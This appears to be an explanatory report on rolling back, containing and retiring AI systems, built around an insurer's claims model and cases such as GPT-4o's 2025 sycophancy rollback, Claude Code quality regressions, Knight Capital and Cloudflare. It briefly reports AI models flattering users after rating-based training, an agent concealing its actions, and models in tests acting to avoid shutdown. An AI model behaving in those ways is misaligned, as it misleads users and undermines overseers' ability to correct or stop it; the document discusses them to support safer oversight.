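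Graded containment means limiting a system in steps, for example by slowing it, removing one capability or holding one type of decision, and shutting it down only as the last step. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, prefers containment to a kill switch. Its main advantage is that people will use it sooner. A manager whose only option is a full shutdown must be fairly sure that the harm justifies 2,800 delays, and will probably wait for a second bad audit. With graded controls, the manager can hold 900 claims after the first bad audit without harming customers. Graded controls also take more work, because each must be tested separately and covered in training, and an untested control may fail when it is needed.

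Lack of technology is less of an obstacle than it was. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that commercial technology already supports 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, but only if the organization running the model cooperates.

The choice between a partial hold and a full stop depends mostly on whether the operator knows where the fault is and whether the system can act outside its limits. The claims model can't send a refusal by another route, and an audit can locate its errors, so the insurer should start with the narrowest hold that covers the fault. If an agent has begun to conceal its actions, its operator can't reliably tell which restrictions are working, so a full stop should come first, even though it interrupts some harmless work.

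The Kill Switch Act has a similar emphasis. It would require covered companies to be able to shut their systems down, but Homeland Security would only have to "consider" requiring graded measures, such as moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Homeland Security would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A supplier with thousands of business customers may find disruption the harder question, because it can't see most of what its customers have built.

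## Rolling back to an earlier version

If the wrongful refusals began with last week's update, the insurer's best fallback is probably the previous version. But an AI system has many parts that change at different times, and restoring only some of them can cause new errors. The system may also have taken actions since the update that a rollback can't undo.

### What a version contains

Engineers often use "version" to mean only the model's weights, but the insurer's decisions depend on much more. The table assumes the claims system includes a language model that reads documents and looks up policy wording.

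| Part | In the claims example | What can happen if it doesn't match the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that turn a claim into a score | The scores no longer mean what the threshold assumes |
| Code | The program that prepares each claim and acts on the score | The model gets its inputs in the wrong order or units |
| Prompts | Written instructions for reading a repair estimate | The model answers in a layout that the code can't read |
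| Thresholds | The score above which the system refuses a claim | Refusals jump or collapse |
| Input features | Facts such as the start date of the policy | Blanks or zeros replace facts the model needs |
| Retrieval index | The searchable store of policy wording and past claims | The model finds the wrong passages, or none |
| Tool permissions | Approval of payments up to a set amount | The old version regains access that the insurer had withdrawn |
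| Settings | How long the model may reason before it answers | Quality changes although the weights are the same |

Suppose the updated model gives lower scores than the old one, so the insurer lowered its refusal threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 with the update. If engineers now restore the old weights but forget to reset the threshold, the system will refuse every claim that scores between 0.6 and 0.8, which the old version approved. If one claim in 20 falls in that range, the insurer will refuse 210 more claims a day. The old weights and the new threshold each worked well in their own release, but nobody tested them together.

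The simplest protection is to store all the parts under one release number, restore them together and log the number with every decision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a longer list that includes the routing of requests and any steps for converting stored data. It also recommends testing the whole recovery procedure, since an informal instruction to restore the old prompt isn't enough.

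Permissions are an exception to restoring everything together. If the security team has withdrawn the system's access to medical files since the old release, a complete rollback would restore that access. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes software that compares the permissions, tools and memory access of two versions. An engineer can run such a comparison before the rollback and keep the stricter permissions.

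Restoring a single part can still be sensible if the boundaries between parts are stable. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large conversational assistant whose engineers log each component separately and roll back only the one that failed. They can do this because the components exchange information in a fixed format. An insurer that has never defined such formats is safer restoring the whole release.

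### Three changes to Claude Code

A well-documented case from 2026 involved no change to a model's weights. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained for about six weeks that it had become worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a setting, a piece of code and a prompt:

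- **March 4:** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the screen appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7, after 34 days.
- **March 26:** Anthropic released code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.
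- **April 16:** Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. It removed the instruction on April 20, after four days.

The first and third remedies were rollbacks, while the second was a repair. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. Early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic found the fault in the prompt by removing lines one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

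Reversing the changes was quick compared with finding which ones to reverse. A dated list of every change, including prompt and settings changes that seem too small to count as a release, would shorten such searches, as would making one change at a time. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the tool less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public.

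### Releasing a new version in stages

An organization can make rollback much easier by first giving a new version only a small share of the work. Engineers call this a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before they expand it. The rest of the system still runs the old version and serves as the control.

For the insurer, the steps would be:

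1. Keep the current release complete and ready to run, and note that it is known to be good.
2. Run recorded claims through the new version without acting on its answers.
3. Send a random 5% of new claims to the new version.
4. Compare its errors with those of the old version over the same days.
5. Switch back if the new version is worse. Otherwise, raise its share in steps.
6. After any switch, confirm that every server runs the intended version.

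Suppose the new version gets 5% of claims wrong, compared with 2% for the old one. In a trial on 5% of traffic, it decides 210 claims a day and makes about six extra errors. On full release, it would make 126 extra errors a day. Google gives a similar example, where a version that receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those raises the overall failure rate by one percentage point.

The small share also makes the fault harder to see. During the trial, the insurer's overall error rate would rise only from 2% to 2.15%, and the daily audit of 200 decisions would find 4.3 errors on average instead of 4. The trial therefore needs its own audit. Checking all 210 claims in it would take about six people a day. If the alarm were set at ten errors, this audit would catch the bad version on about 60% of days.

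A longer trial would make a difference in error rates easier to detect. Over five days, the new version would decide 1,050 claims. Auditors would find about 21 errors if it were as good as the old version, and about 53 if its error rate were 5%. At the 5% rate, the trial would cause about 32 extra errors, a quarter of the number a full release would cause in a single day.

Published advice on the size and length of trials varies. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting with 1–5% of traffic, while *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours. Two days may be enough to notice slow answers or a rise in error messages, but the insurer would not learn about wrongful refusals from complaints in that time, because complaints take weeks to arrive.

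Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and then comparing results before and after. If the insurer switched on Monday and a storm hit on Tuesday, nobody could tell whether the storm or the update had raised the refusal rate.

Staged release delays good updates as well as bad ones. If an update would cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, limiting it to 5% of claims for five days means about 600 errors that an immediate release would have prevented. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured this trade-off on 13 streams of changing data. When they weighted retraining a model no more heavily than one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage, and with it rollback, gave better results on 11 of the 13. When they gave retraining more weight, their full policy beat three simpler ones at once on four streams, but only within a limited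 range of weights.

The insurer is probably closer to the second situation, since training and approving a claims model costs far more than one wrong decision. The study also counts every error equally, so it understates the value of a trial if a bad release could do severe harm. But the study gives the insurer a reason to shorten the trial when the update fixes a known fault.

### The GPT-4o update

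A trial can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on April 29. The faulty version was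 therefore in general use for about four days.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its offline tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

Part of the problem was that the training and the trial relied on similar evidence. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses those ratings, among other measures, in its small trials. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether it pleases them. The insurer would make the same mistake if it trained a model to reduce complaints and then judged the trial by the number of complaints, since a model could lower that number by approving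 claims it should refuse.

The prompt change was a useful first step because OpenAI could make it in hours. It also paired the faulty weights with a new prompt, a combination that had received little testing. That seems acceptable for a day, but a patched version shouldn't stay in service just because the complaints have stopped.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The last step in the list, checking every server, can prevent large losses. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server. Knight's system was an automated router, not AI, and it used fixed rules to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. But the mistakes could happen with any software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes them in detail.

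Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it wrote new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to orders, that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days, starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on seven of eight servers. Nobody noticed that the eighth still had the old code.

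On the morning of August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had its counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, with an average loss of roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff then reasonably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But they didn't roll back the flag, which incoming orders still carried. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss came after this step. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that.

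From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. Knight settled the case for $12 million, according to the *Knight Capital Americas LLC* record in an NYU law school database, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

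The insurer could miss a server in the same way. If it runs the claims model on eight servers and one keeps the faulty version after a rollback, that server will decide 525 claims a day and make about 16 extra errors. The daily audit probably won't reveal this, because the average number of errors it finds rises only from four to just under five. Searching the decision log for the withdrawn release number is more reliable. The number should not appear in any entry made after the switch.

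### Cloudflare's restored file

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had to roll back an input file for one of its models during its worst outage since 2019. The model scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. It needs the file, which lists its input features, and Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

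On November 18, 2025, a change to a database caused duplicate entries in the file. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed and websites began returning errors. The times below are in UTC and come from Cloudflare (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
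| 11:28 | Customers' websites began to show errors |
| 13:05 | Engineers moved two affected services to an earlier version of the traffic software |
| 13:37 | They began work on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stopped the production of new files and confirmed that the old one worked |
| 14:30 | They sent the old file to the whole network, and most services recovered |
| 17:06 | The last services recovered |

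The engineers took over two hours to decide to restore the file, and the restoration took 53 minutes. They were slow to diagnose the problem partly because the database was changing in stages. Some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack.

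The earlier version of the traffic software had the same underlying problem, though it did less damage. It didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. It was better to roll back the file, because the fault was in it. Engineers also had to stop new files from being produced automatically, or a bad one could have replaced the restored file within minutes.

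As service recovered, people who had been unable to log in tried again, and the backlog disrupted Cloudflare's control panel from about 14:40 to 15:30. An insurer that restores its claims model should likewise expect customers and staff to resubmit claims.

Cloudflare sends these files everywhere quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, so a five-day trial would be too slow. But when a file crashes the software, the crash happens almost at once, so testing it on a handful of machines for a few minutes would probably have caught the problem.

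### When the old version no longer fits

Even a complete and correctly installed old version may fail because its environment has changed. Stored data is a common cause. If the new version writes reason codes in a new format for a week, the old version may be unable to read the insurer's 29,400 claim records from that week. arc42's *Canary deployment*, a guide to software quality, notes that during a trial, traffic can return to the old version immediately, but correct results also depend on whether the new version's writes to shared data are compatible. The insurer can have the new version write both formats until it no longer expects to roll back, or prepare and test a program that converts the records.

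Embeddings cause a less visible version of this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that software can find similar texts by comparing numbers. Comparing embeddings from two different models usually gives meaningless results, even if the lists are the same length. If the update replaced the embeddings of all past claims, the restored model will search an index built with the newer model, and may return unrelated claims without any error message. Operators can prevent this by keeping the old index and adding new claims to both indexes while rollback remains possible.

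Monitoring can fail for the same reason. *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline. After the model changes, the baseline may produce false alarms or false reassurance. The paper proposes suspending the agent, rebuilding the baseline and testing again before the agent returns. This rule is strict and would add to the delay during a rollback. An organization can avoid most of this work by keeping the old baseline with the old release.

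Data drift, a gradual change in the cases a model receives, is harder to prepare for. If repair prices have risen by a fifth since the insurer trained the old version, that version may reject normal invoices as inflated. The insurer can check for this by running the old version on recent claims every month.

When a model has been retrained on a faulty data feed, rolling back may not solve the problem. The older model still has to read that feed until somebody repairs it, as with the blank policy dates in the claims example. Sadeghian and colleagues designed one of their data streams to show the benefit of rolling back after such retraining. Their policy did roll back on that stream, but it still did worse than policies that only retrained. The result comes from one artificial stream, so it isn't conclusive.

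People adapt to a new version too. If it reads handwritten forms well, staff may stop checking them, but the restored version may read them badly. Before a rollback, the insurer should tell staff which old faults will return.

Sometimes an old version cannot be restored because the supplier has withdrawn it. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that users in November 2026 mourned its coming loss and considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Hosted models may also change without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the exact model identifier, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded cases after each update. It considers a change in output format more likely than a loss of reasoning ability, and software can easily detect format changes.

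Prompts may need revision whenever the model changes, whether it is upgraded or rolled back. *AURA* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in recommendation software. The developers version its prompts and test them against past results before they upgrade the model.

### Why agents are harder to roll back

So far the claims model has only made decisions that other software carries out. Suppose the insurer turns it into an agent that can send emails, pay claims and delete files by itself. Restoring last week's version stops the new one from acting, but it doesn't recall the emails, reverse the payments or recover the deleted files.

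*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers. The first is its context, the information it is working with, which engineers can always return to an earlier point because it is only data. The second is the outside world, which they can restore only in part, depending on what the agent did. An action is reversible if another action exactly undoes it. It is compensable if nothing exactly undoes it but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost would be prohibitive.

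| What the claims agent did | Kind of action | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Marked an urgent claim as ordinary | Reversible, if nobody has acted on it yet | Change the mark back |
| Emailed a customer a wrongful refusal | Compensable | Send a correction, though the customer has read the first email |
| Paid a repair firm twice | Compensable, if the firm returns the money | Ask for a refund |
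| Deleted the only photograph of the damage | Irreversible | Decide the claim without it |
| Sent one customer's medical records to another | Irreversible | Limit further spread and tell the people affected |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that improving the model cannot reduce the cost of undoing an action already taken, because a better model can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it matters when a supplier offers a more capable model as the answer to the last one's mistakes. The new model may make fewer mistakes, but the insurer still has to find the customers who received the old emails and correct their cases.

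The labels also depend on circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition, so it can't undo a leak.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers reading without changing anything, and 115 in the highest, which includes sending information to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with the help of AI, only 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 became stricter, so the number of tools with irreversible effects is uncertain.

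### Undoing an agent's actions

Restoring a saved copy of everything an agent touched undoes the agent's work, but it can also erase changes that other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files, databases and Git, a system that tracks changes to code. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edits. Merging the two sets of changes preserved both if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that someone else had added since. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would not have revealed the loss.

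*EvoUndo* (2026) reports that restoring a full copy failed in all 300 tasks that required removing one change while keeping a later one. This was inevitable, since restoring a full copy always erases later changes. Targeted recovery programs written by a language model succeeded in 243 of 300 tasks in one version of the test and 131 in the other. They are too unreliable to run on customers' files without a check.

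Restarting an agent can also make it repeat an action. Suppose it pays a claim and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and may pay again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure. Agents completed 83.5% of trials under normal conditions, but when a confirmation went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. When they simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

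The main experiment used two small open models, so its success rates are a poor guide to the best current agents, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial models. The risk of duplicates depends more on the service that receives the request than on the model. An idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request, eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported it. On five tasks without any such protection, retrying produced a duplicate in all 400 trials.

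A rollback can defeat even this safeguard. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a case in which engineers restore an agent to a point before it made a payment. The language model then writes a new reference number for the same payment, so the bank accepts it as a new transaction. The insurer's software, not the language model, should therefore create the reference from the claim number and store it where a rollback won't change it.

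Researchers have also borrowed ideas from databases. In the saga pattern, which dates from 1987, each step of a long task has a matching step that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply similar ideas to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating steps in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. *Cordon* (2026) instead holds back an agent's changes until a group of them is ready to take effect. Its median rollback took about four milliseconds in 15 trials, which suggests speed isn't the obstacle to undoing changes the system still controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined and that undoing outside effects was rarer still.

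An undo button can make matters worse if staff trust it too much. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that shows in advance what a rollback would restore and which effects it couldn't reverse.

Another approach is to require a person's approval before any action that would be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the workload from 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing malicious happened. Their rule would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. If the insurer's agent needed approvals at that rate for every claim, staff would receive about 6,600 requests a day. They would have seconds for each and would probably start approving them unread.

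The insurer can reserve approvals for large payments and rare actions, and use delays for the rest. It can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days and hold refusal emails for an hour before sending them. Even if every decision produced an email, no more than about 525 would be waiting at once, and anyone who discovered a fault could cancel them before they reached customers.

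## Retiring a system for good

A rollback leaves some version of the claims model in service, but retirement removes every version, including the earlier ones the insurer would have rolled back to. The replacement therefore needs its own fallback before the old model is removed. Retirement is also less urgent than an emergency, so it is easy to leave half finished.

The Bureau of Land Management's *Information System Decommissioning Guide* (2011) is the most complete of the guides to retiring ordinary software that NIST cites. It requires staff to first move the old system's functions and data to the new one, and officials to sign a certificate that the move succeeded. Staff may plan and carry out the shutdown only after officials sign it. The shutdown ends with a second certificate and a review.

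### The procedure in order

The table adapts that sequence to the claims example and adds steps that an AI system needs.

| Step | In the claims example | Evidence it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the retirement and record the reason | The head of claims approves the reason, the date and the replacement | A signed page with the dependency map attached |
| 2. Tell those affected | Staff, customers and every team on the map learn the date, the reason and whom to contact | Dated notices, and a reply from each team |
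| 3. Freeze changes | Engineers stop all updates except urgent fixes | The final release number and a list of any later fixes |
| 4. Move users to the replacement | The finance team, the storm-damage model and the fraud model switch to new sources | Test results from each team, and no more calls from them in the old model's log |
| 5. Run both side by side | Both models score every claim, but only the old one's decisions take effect | A list of disagreements and which model was right |
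| 6. Cut traffic in stages | The replacement decides 5% of claims, then 20%, 50% and 100% | An audit result and a named approver for each stage |
| 7. Disable | Engineers stop the old model everywhere but can still restart it | The time at which each copy stopped |
| 8. Revoke access | The security team turns off keys, accounts and scheduled jobs | A list of them, with dates |
| 9. Confirm | Someone outside the project checks that the model is off | Failed test calls, empty logs and a final bill |
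| 10. Close the inventory entry | The owner marks the model as retired | An entry that links to all the evidence above |

Some of these steps overlap. The fraud model, for example, can't learn from the replacement's scores until the replacement has been scoring claims for a while.

The Bureau's four approval forms have a total of 42 signature lines, although one official may fill several. An insurer can manage with far fewer, but it should copy the rule that nobody starts the shutdown until someone has accepted the replacement. The *Application Lifecycle Framework* (2021), federal guidance on moving software to the cloud, has the same rule and places contract termination after acceptance. An insurer should wait to end its contract until it also has copies of the supplier's logs and bills, because it will need them to prove that the model is off.

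Contracts also affect the schedule. The General Services Administration's planning steps include reviewing expiry dates and renewal options. If the old model's license renews for a year on July 1, retiring it on July 15 could be expensive.

Australia's *Statement 40* requires agencies to give notice of the retirement date and to offer support and information about alternative systems. It's worth insisting on a reply from each team, since an unanswered email is weak evidence that the team has prepared.

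### What AI adds

Testing is the biggest difference between replacing an AI model and replacing conventional software. When an agency replaces a payroll program, testers can check that the old and new programs calculate the same pay. When an insurer replaces a claims model, the old and new models will disagree on some claims even when both work well, so the insurer has to find out which one is right and how often.

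Once the Bureau decides to retire a system, it freezes the final version. For the claims model, that means freezing the whole release, not just the weights. The Bureau also lists every connection to other systems, but such a list would not include what the fraud model learned from old scores.

The guide is weakest on proving that a system has been shut down. The Bureau requires a test plan for the migration but not for the shutdown, and the final certificate relies on officials' word. That may have been good enough for a program on a server that staff could unplug and send for recycling, but an AI system may run in several cloud regions and hold keys to other companies' services.

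### Running both side by side

If the old model and the replacement each get 2% of claims wrong, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 165 of the day's 4,200 claims, few enough for five of the reserve staff to review. One of the models is wrong in each case, so reviewers spend no time on claims that both got right.

If the replacement gets 5% wrong, the two models will give different answers on about 286 claims a day, and the replacement will be wrong on 206 of them. A random audit of 200 claims would find only about ten of its errors.

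The comparison can't reveal errors that both models make. If the insurer trained the replacement on the old model's decisions, both may refuse the same valid claims, so the random audit should continue. The trial should also run through a month-end, when the finance team exports the scores.

### A fast cut or a slow one?

A gradual switch does the most harm when the old model is faulty. Suppose the old model gets 5% of claims wrong and the replacement gets 2% wrong. If the insurer sends 5% of claims to the replacement for five days, then 20% for five days, then 50% for five days before moving the rest, customers will receive about 1,420 more wrong decisions than they would after an immediate switch.

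A fast cut does the most harm when the old model is sound and the replacement is faulty. If the error rates were reversed, the replacement would make about 230 extra wrong decisions on average before the daily audit caught the fault, provided claims could be returned to the old model. Based on these numbers, a fast cut is the better choice when the old model has a known fault.

But the insurer can avoid most of the harm from a slow cut if both models keep scoring every claim and staff decide the claims on which the models disagree. At error rates of 5% and 2%, staff would have to decide about 286 claims a day, which would take eight people. If they decide correctly, only errors that both models make will reach customers, about four a day if the errors are unrelated.

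Retiring a system slowly has benefits that error counts don't measure. Failures in monthly jobs can show up while the old model can still be restored, and staff have time to learn where the replacement goes wrong. But people put off switching for as long as the old system works, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude. Running two systems also gives attackers more accounts to steal, and engineers tend to neglect the one being retired.

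Retiring a sound model gradually, with a fixed final date, seems best. If the model is faulty on only one group of claims, the insurer can disengage it from that group at once and retire it slowly from the rest. If an attacker has control of the system, speed matters more than continuity, so the insurer should disable it immediately and rely on its fallback.

### Revoking access

Switching off a model doesn't cancel its access to other systems or their access to it. The General Services Administration's list of components to retire includes test environments and system user IDs, and an AI system usually has more components than those.

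| What remains | How it can cause trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Anyone with a copy can still call the supplier's model at the insurer's expense | Cancel the key with whoever issued it. Deleting it from the code is not enough. |
| Service accounts | The agent's account can still approve payments | Disable the account in the payments system |
| Access tokens | A token from before the shutdown may work until it expires, even after a password change | End open sessions and withdraw permissions in each connected service |
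| Scheduled jobs | A nightly job restarts the model, or copies old scores as if they were new | Remove the schedule on every machine that has it |
| Cached answers | An app shows a stored decision without calling the model | Empty the cache and check that the app reports an error |
| Copies in other regions | A standby copy starts when the main one stops responding | Turn off automatic failover before the shutdown |
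| Agents' memory and task lists | A new agent inherits them and resumes an unfinished payment | Cancel open tasks and disconnect the memory |

Standby copies need particular care because they are designed to keep the service running, and their software can't distinguish a retirement from a breakdown. Manifestly's *Server Decommissioning Checklist*, a vendor's template, recommends stopping a service that runs on a group of machines through the software that manages the group, because stopping it on one machine may only cause another to take over.

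The security team should start with the accounts that let the system act, such as those for payments and email. Keys that let others call the model can wait an hour. Before cancelling a shared key, such as the one the storm-damage model uses, the team needs to give the other programs that rely on it their own keys.

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, so shutting down a system must not rely on its cooperation. Engineers should use administrator accounts that an agent can't reach to cut it off from the services it uses.

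Manifestly also recommends disabling accounts first and waiting 30 days before deleting them, in case the team has to restore the service. Disabled accounts can help the team find leftover programs, because each refused login points to a program that is still trying to use the account. A quarterly job might not run within those 30 days, so the insurer could keep the disabled accounts for longer, with their permissions removed and an alarm on any attempt to use them.

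NIST's suggestion to preserve usernames and passwords conflicts with all this. It is better to follow the Bureau of Land Management and document the old system's security features and access rights, so that staff could rebuild it with the same protections. The insurer doesn't need to keep a working password to record that its agent could approve payments up to a set amount.

### Confirming that the system is off

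No single check proves that a system has stopped, because each can miss something.

| Check | Expected result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The logs show no answered requests since the shutdown | Calls that bypass the gateway don't appear in its log |
| Test calls | Calls to every region fail | A mistyped address also fails |
| Charges | Spending on the model falls to zero | Bills arrive late, and a fixed monthly fee can hide some use |
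| Downstream data | No new score, decision or letter comes from the old release | A program may copy an old score and give it today's date |

A failed test call is little evidence that a system has been shut down unless the same call worked before. The tester should make the call the day before the shutdown, save the answer, and repeat the call unchanged afterwards. If it fails only because the access key no longer works, the model may still be running for somebody else. A second test from an administrator's account, or a check of the list of running machines, would show whether it is.

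Some letters will still be in the print queue at shutdown, so the tester has to search by decision time as well as print time. An insurer that runs the model on its own hardware won't have a supplier's bill to look at, but it can check whether the processors are idle.

The tester should come from outside the team that did the work, and should repeat the checks after the next month-end. *An introduction to decommissioning sites*, a US government guide to closing websites, lists removing the site from security scans before confirming that its software, services and accounts are gone. The opposite order seems safer, since a scan may find a forgotten server that still responds to requests.

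The owner should close the inventory entry only after that. The US health agency CMS also has staff review and close any open security problems recorded for the system, and remove references to it from web pages. If a test call succeeds after the entry is closed, the owner should reopen the entry, because nobody maintains or monitors a system listed as retired.

### Copies that nobody can recall

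The procedure works only for copies that the organization controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original download, but other people may have posted copies or trained new models from them. Changing the license may deter companies from using the model, but it doesn't erase existing copies. A legal order to recall the model would have the same limits.

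Copies on customers' devices are a little easier to deal with. Suppose the insurer's phone app contains a small model that estimates repair costs from photographs. An update can remove the model from most phones, but some will be offline, some owners will refuse the update, and others will restore the old app from a backup. The insurer could build in an expiry date, but it must do so before release, and a determined user may get around it.

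The insurer still controls which estimates it accepts. If the app sends its version number with each estimate, the insurer's server can refuse those from the old version and ask for the photographs instead. A developer that has published a model's weights usually has no such server. It can announce the fault, stop distributing the file and offer a better model, but it will never know how many copies are still running, so it should weigh this loss of control before publishing.

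### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Most of the insurer's customers won't care which model reads their claims. GPT-4o was different, because many people talked to it every day. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI withdrew it twice:

- **August 7, 2025:** OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.
- **Within days:** After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours.
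- **January 29, 2026:** OpenAI announced a final date.
- **February 13, 2026:** It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again.
- **April 3, 2026:** Business, enterprise and education customers lost it in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks.

Ordinary users had 15 days' notice of the final withdrawal, while organizations with custom GPTs had 64. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations stayed available, but newer models now write the replies when users continue them.

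OpenAI disengaged GPT-4o from ChatGPT but did not decommission it, because developers could still use the model in their own software through the API. The API did not give ChatGPT's users an exact substitute, however. Wu notes that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o for good mainly because it had improved the personality and creative abilities of later models and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted free users, who did not regain access to the model in August. If it did, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person would lose.

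### What the protesters wanted

Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from X, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu excluded posts too unclear to classify and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the remaining 57,419 by theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and demands.

About 40% of these posts gave a reason, and some gave two. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of the posts with reasons, the model's style and quality in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equal alternative in 28%. About 48% of all the classified posts included a demand. In 46% of those, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 12% concerned a fairer transition, such as more notice or better alternatives, and 1% concerned compensation or another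 remedy.

The percentages describe the movement, not GPT-4o's users in general, because people who were happy to switch had little reason to use the hashtag. They are also provisional, because Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts, with one human coder, and has not yet checked the sorting of themes or demands.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first nine days more closely. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts in the sample, from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, although the study can show only that the two were correlated.

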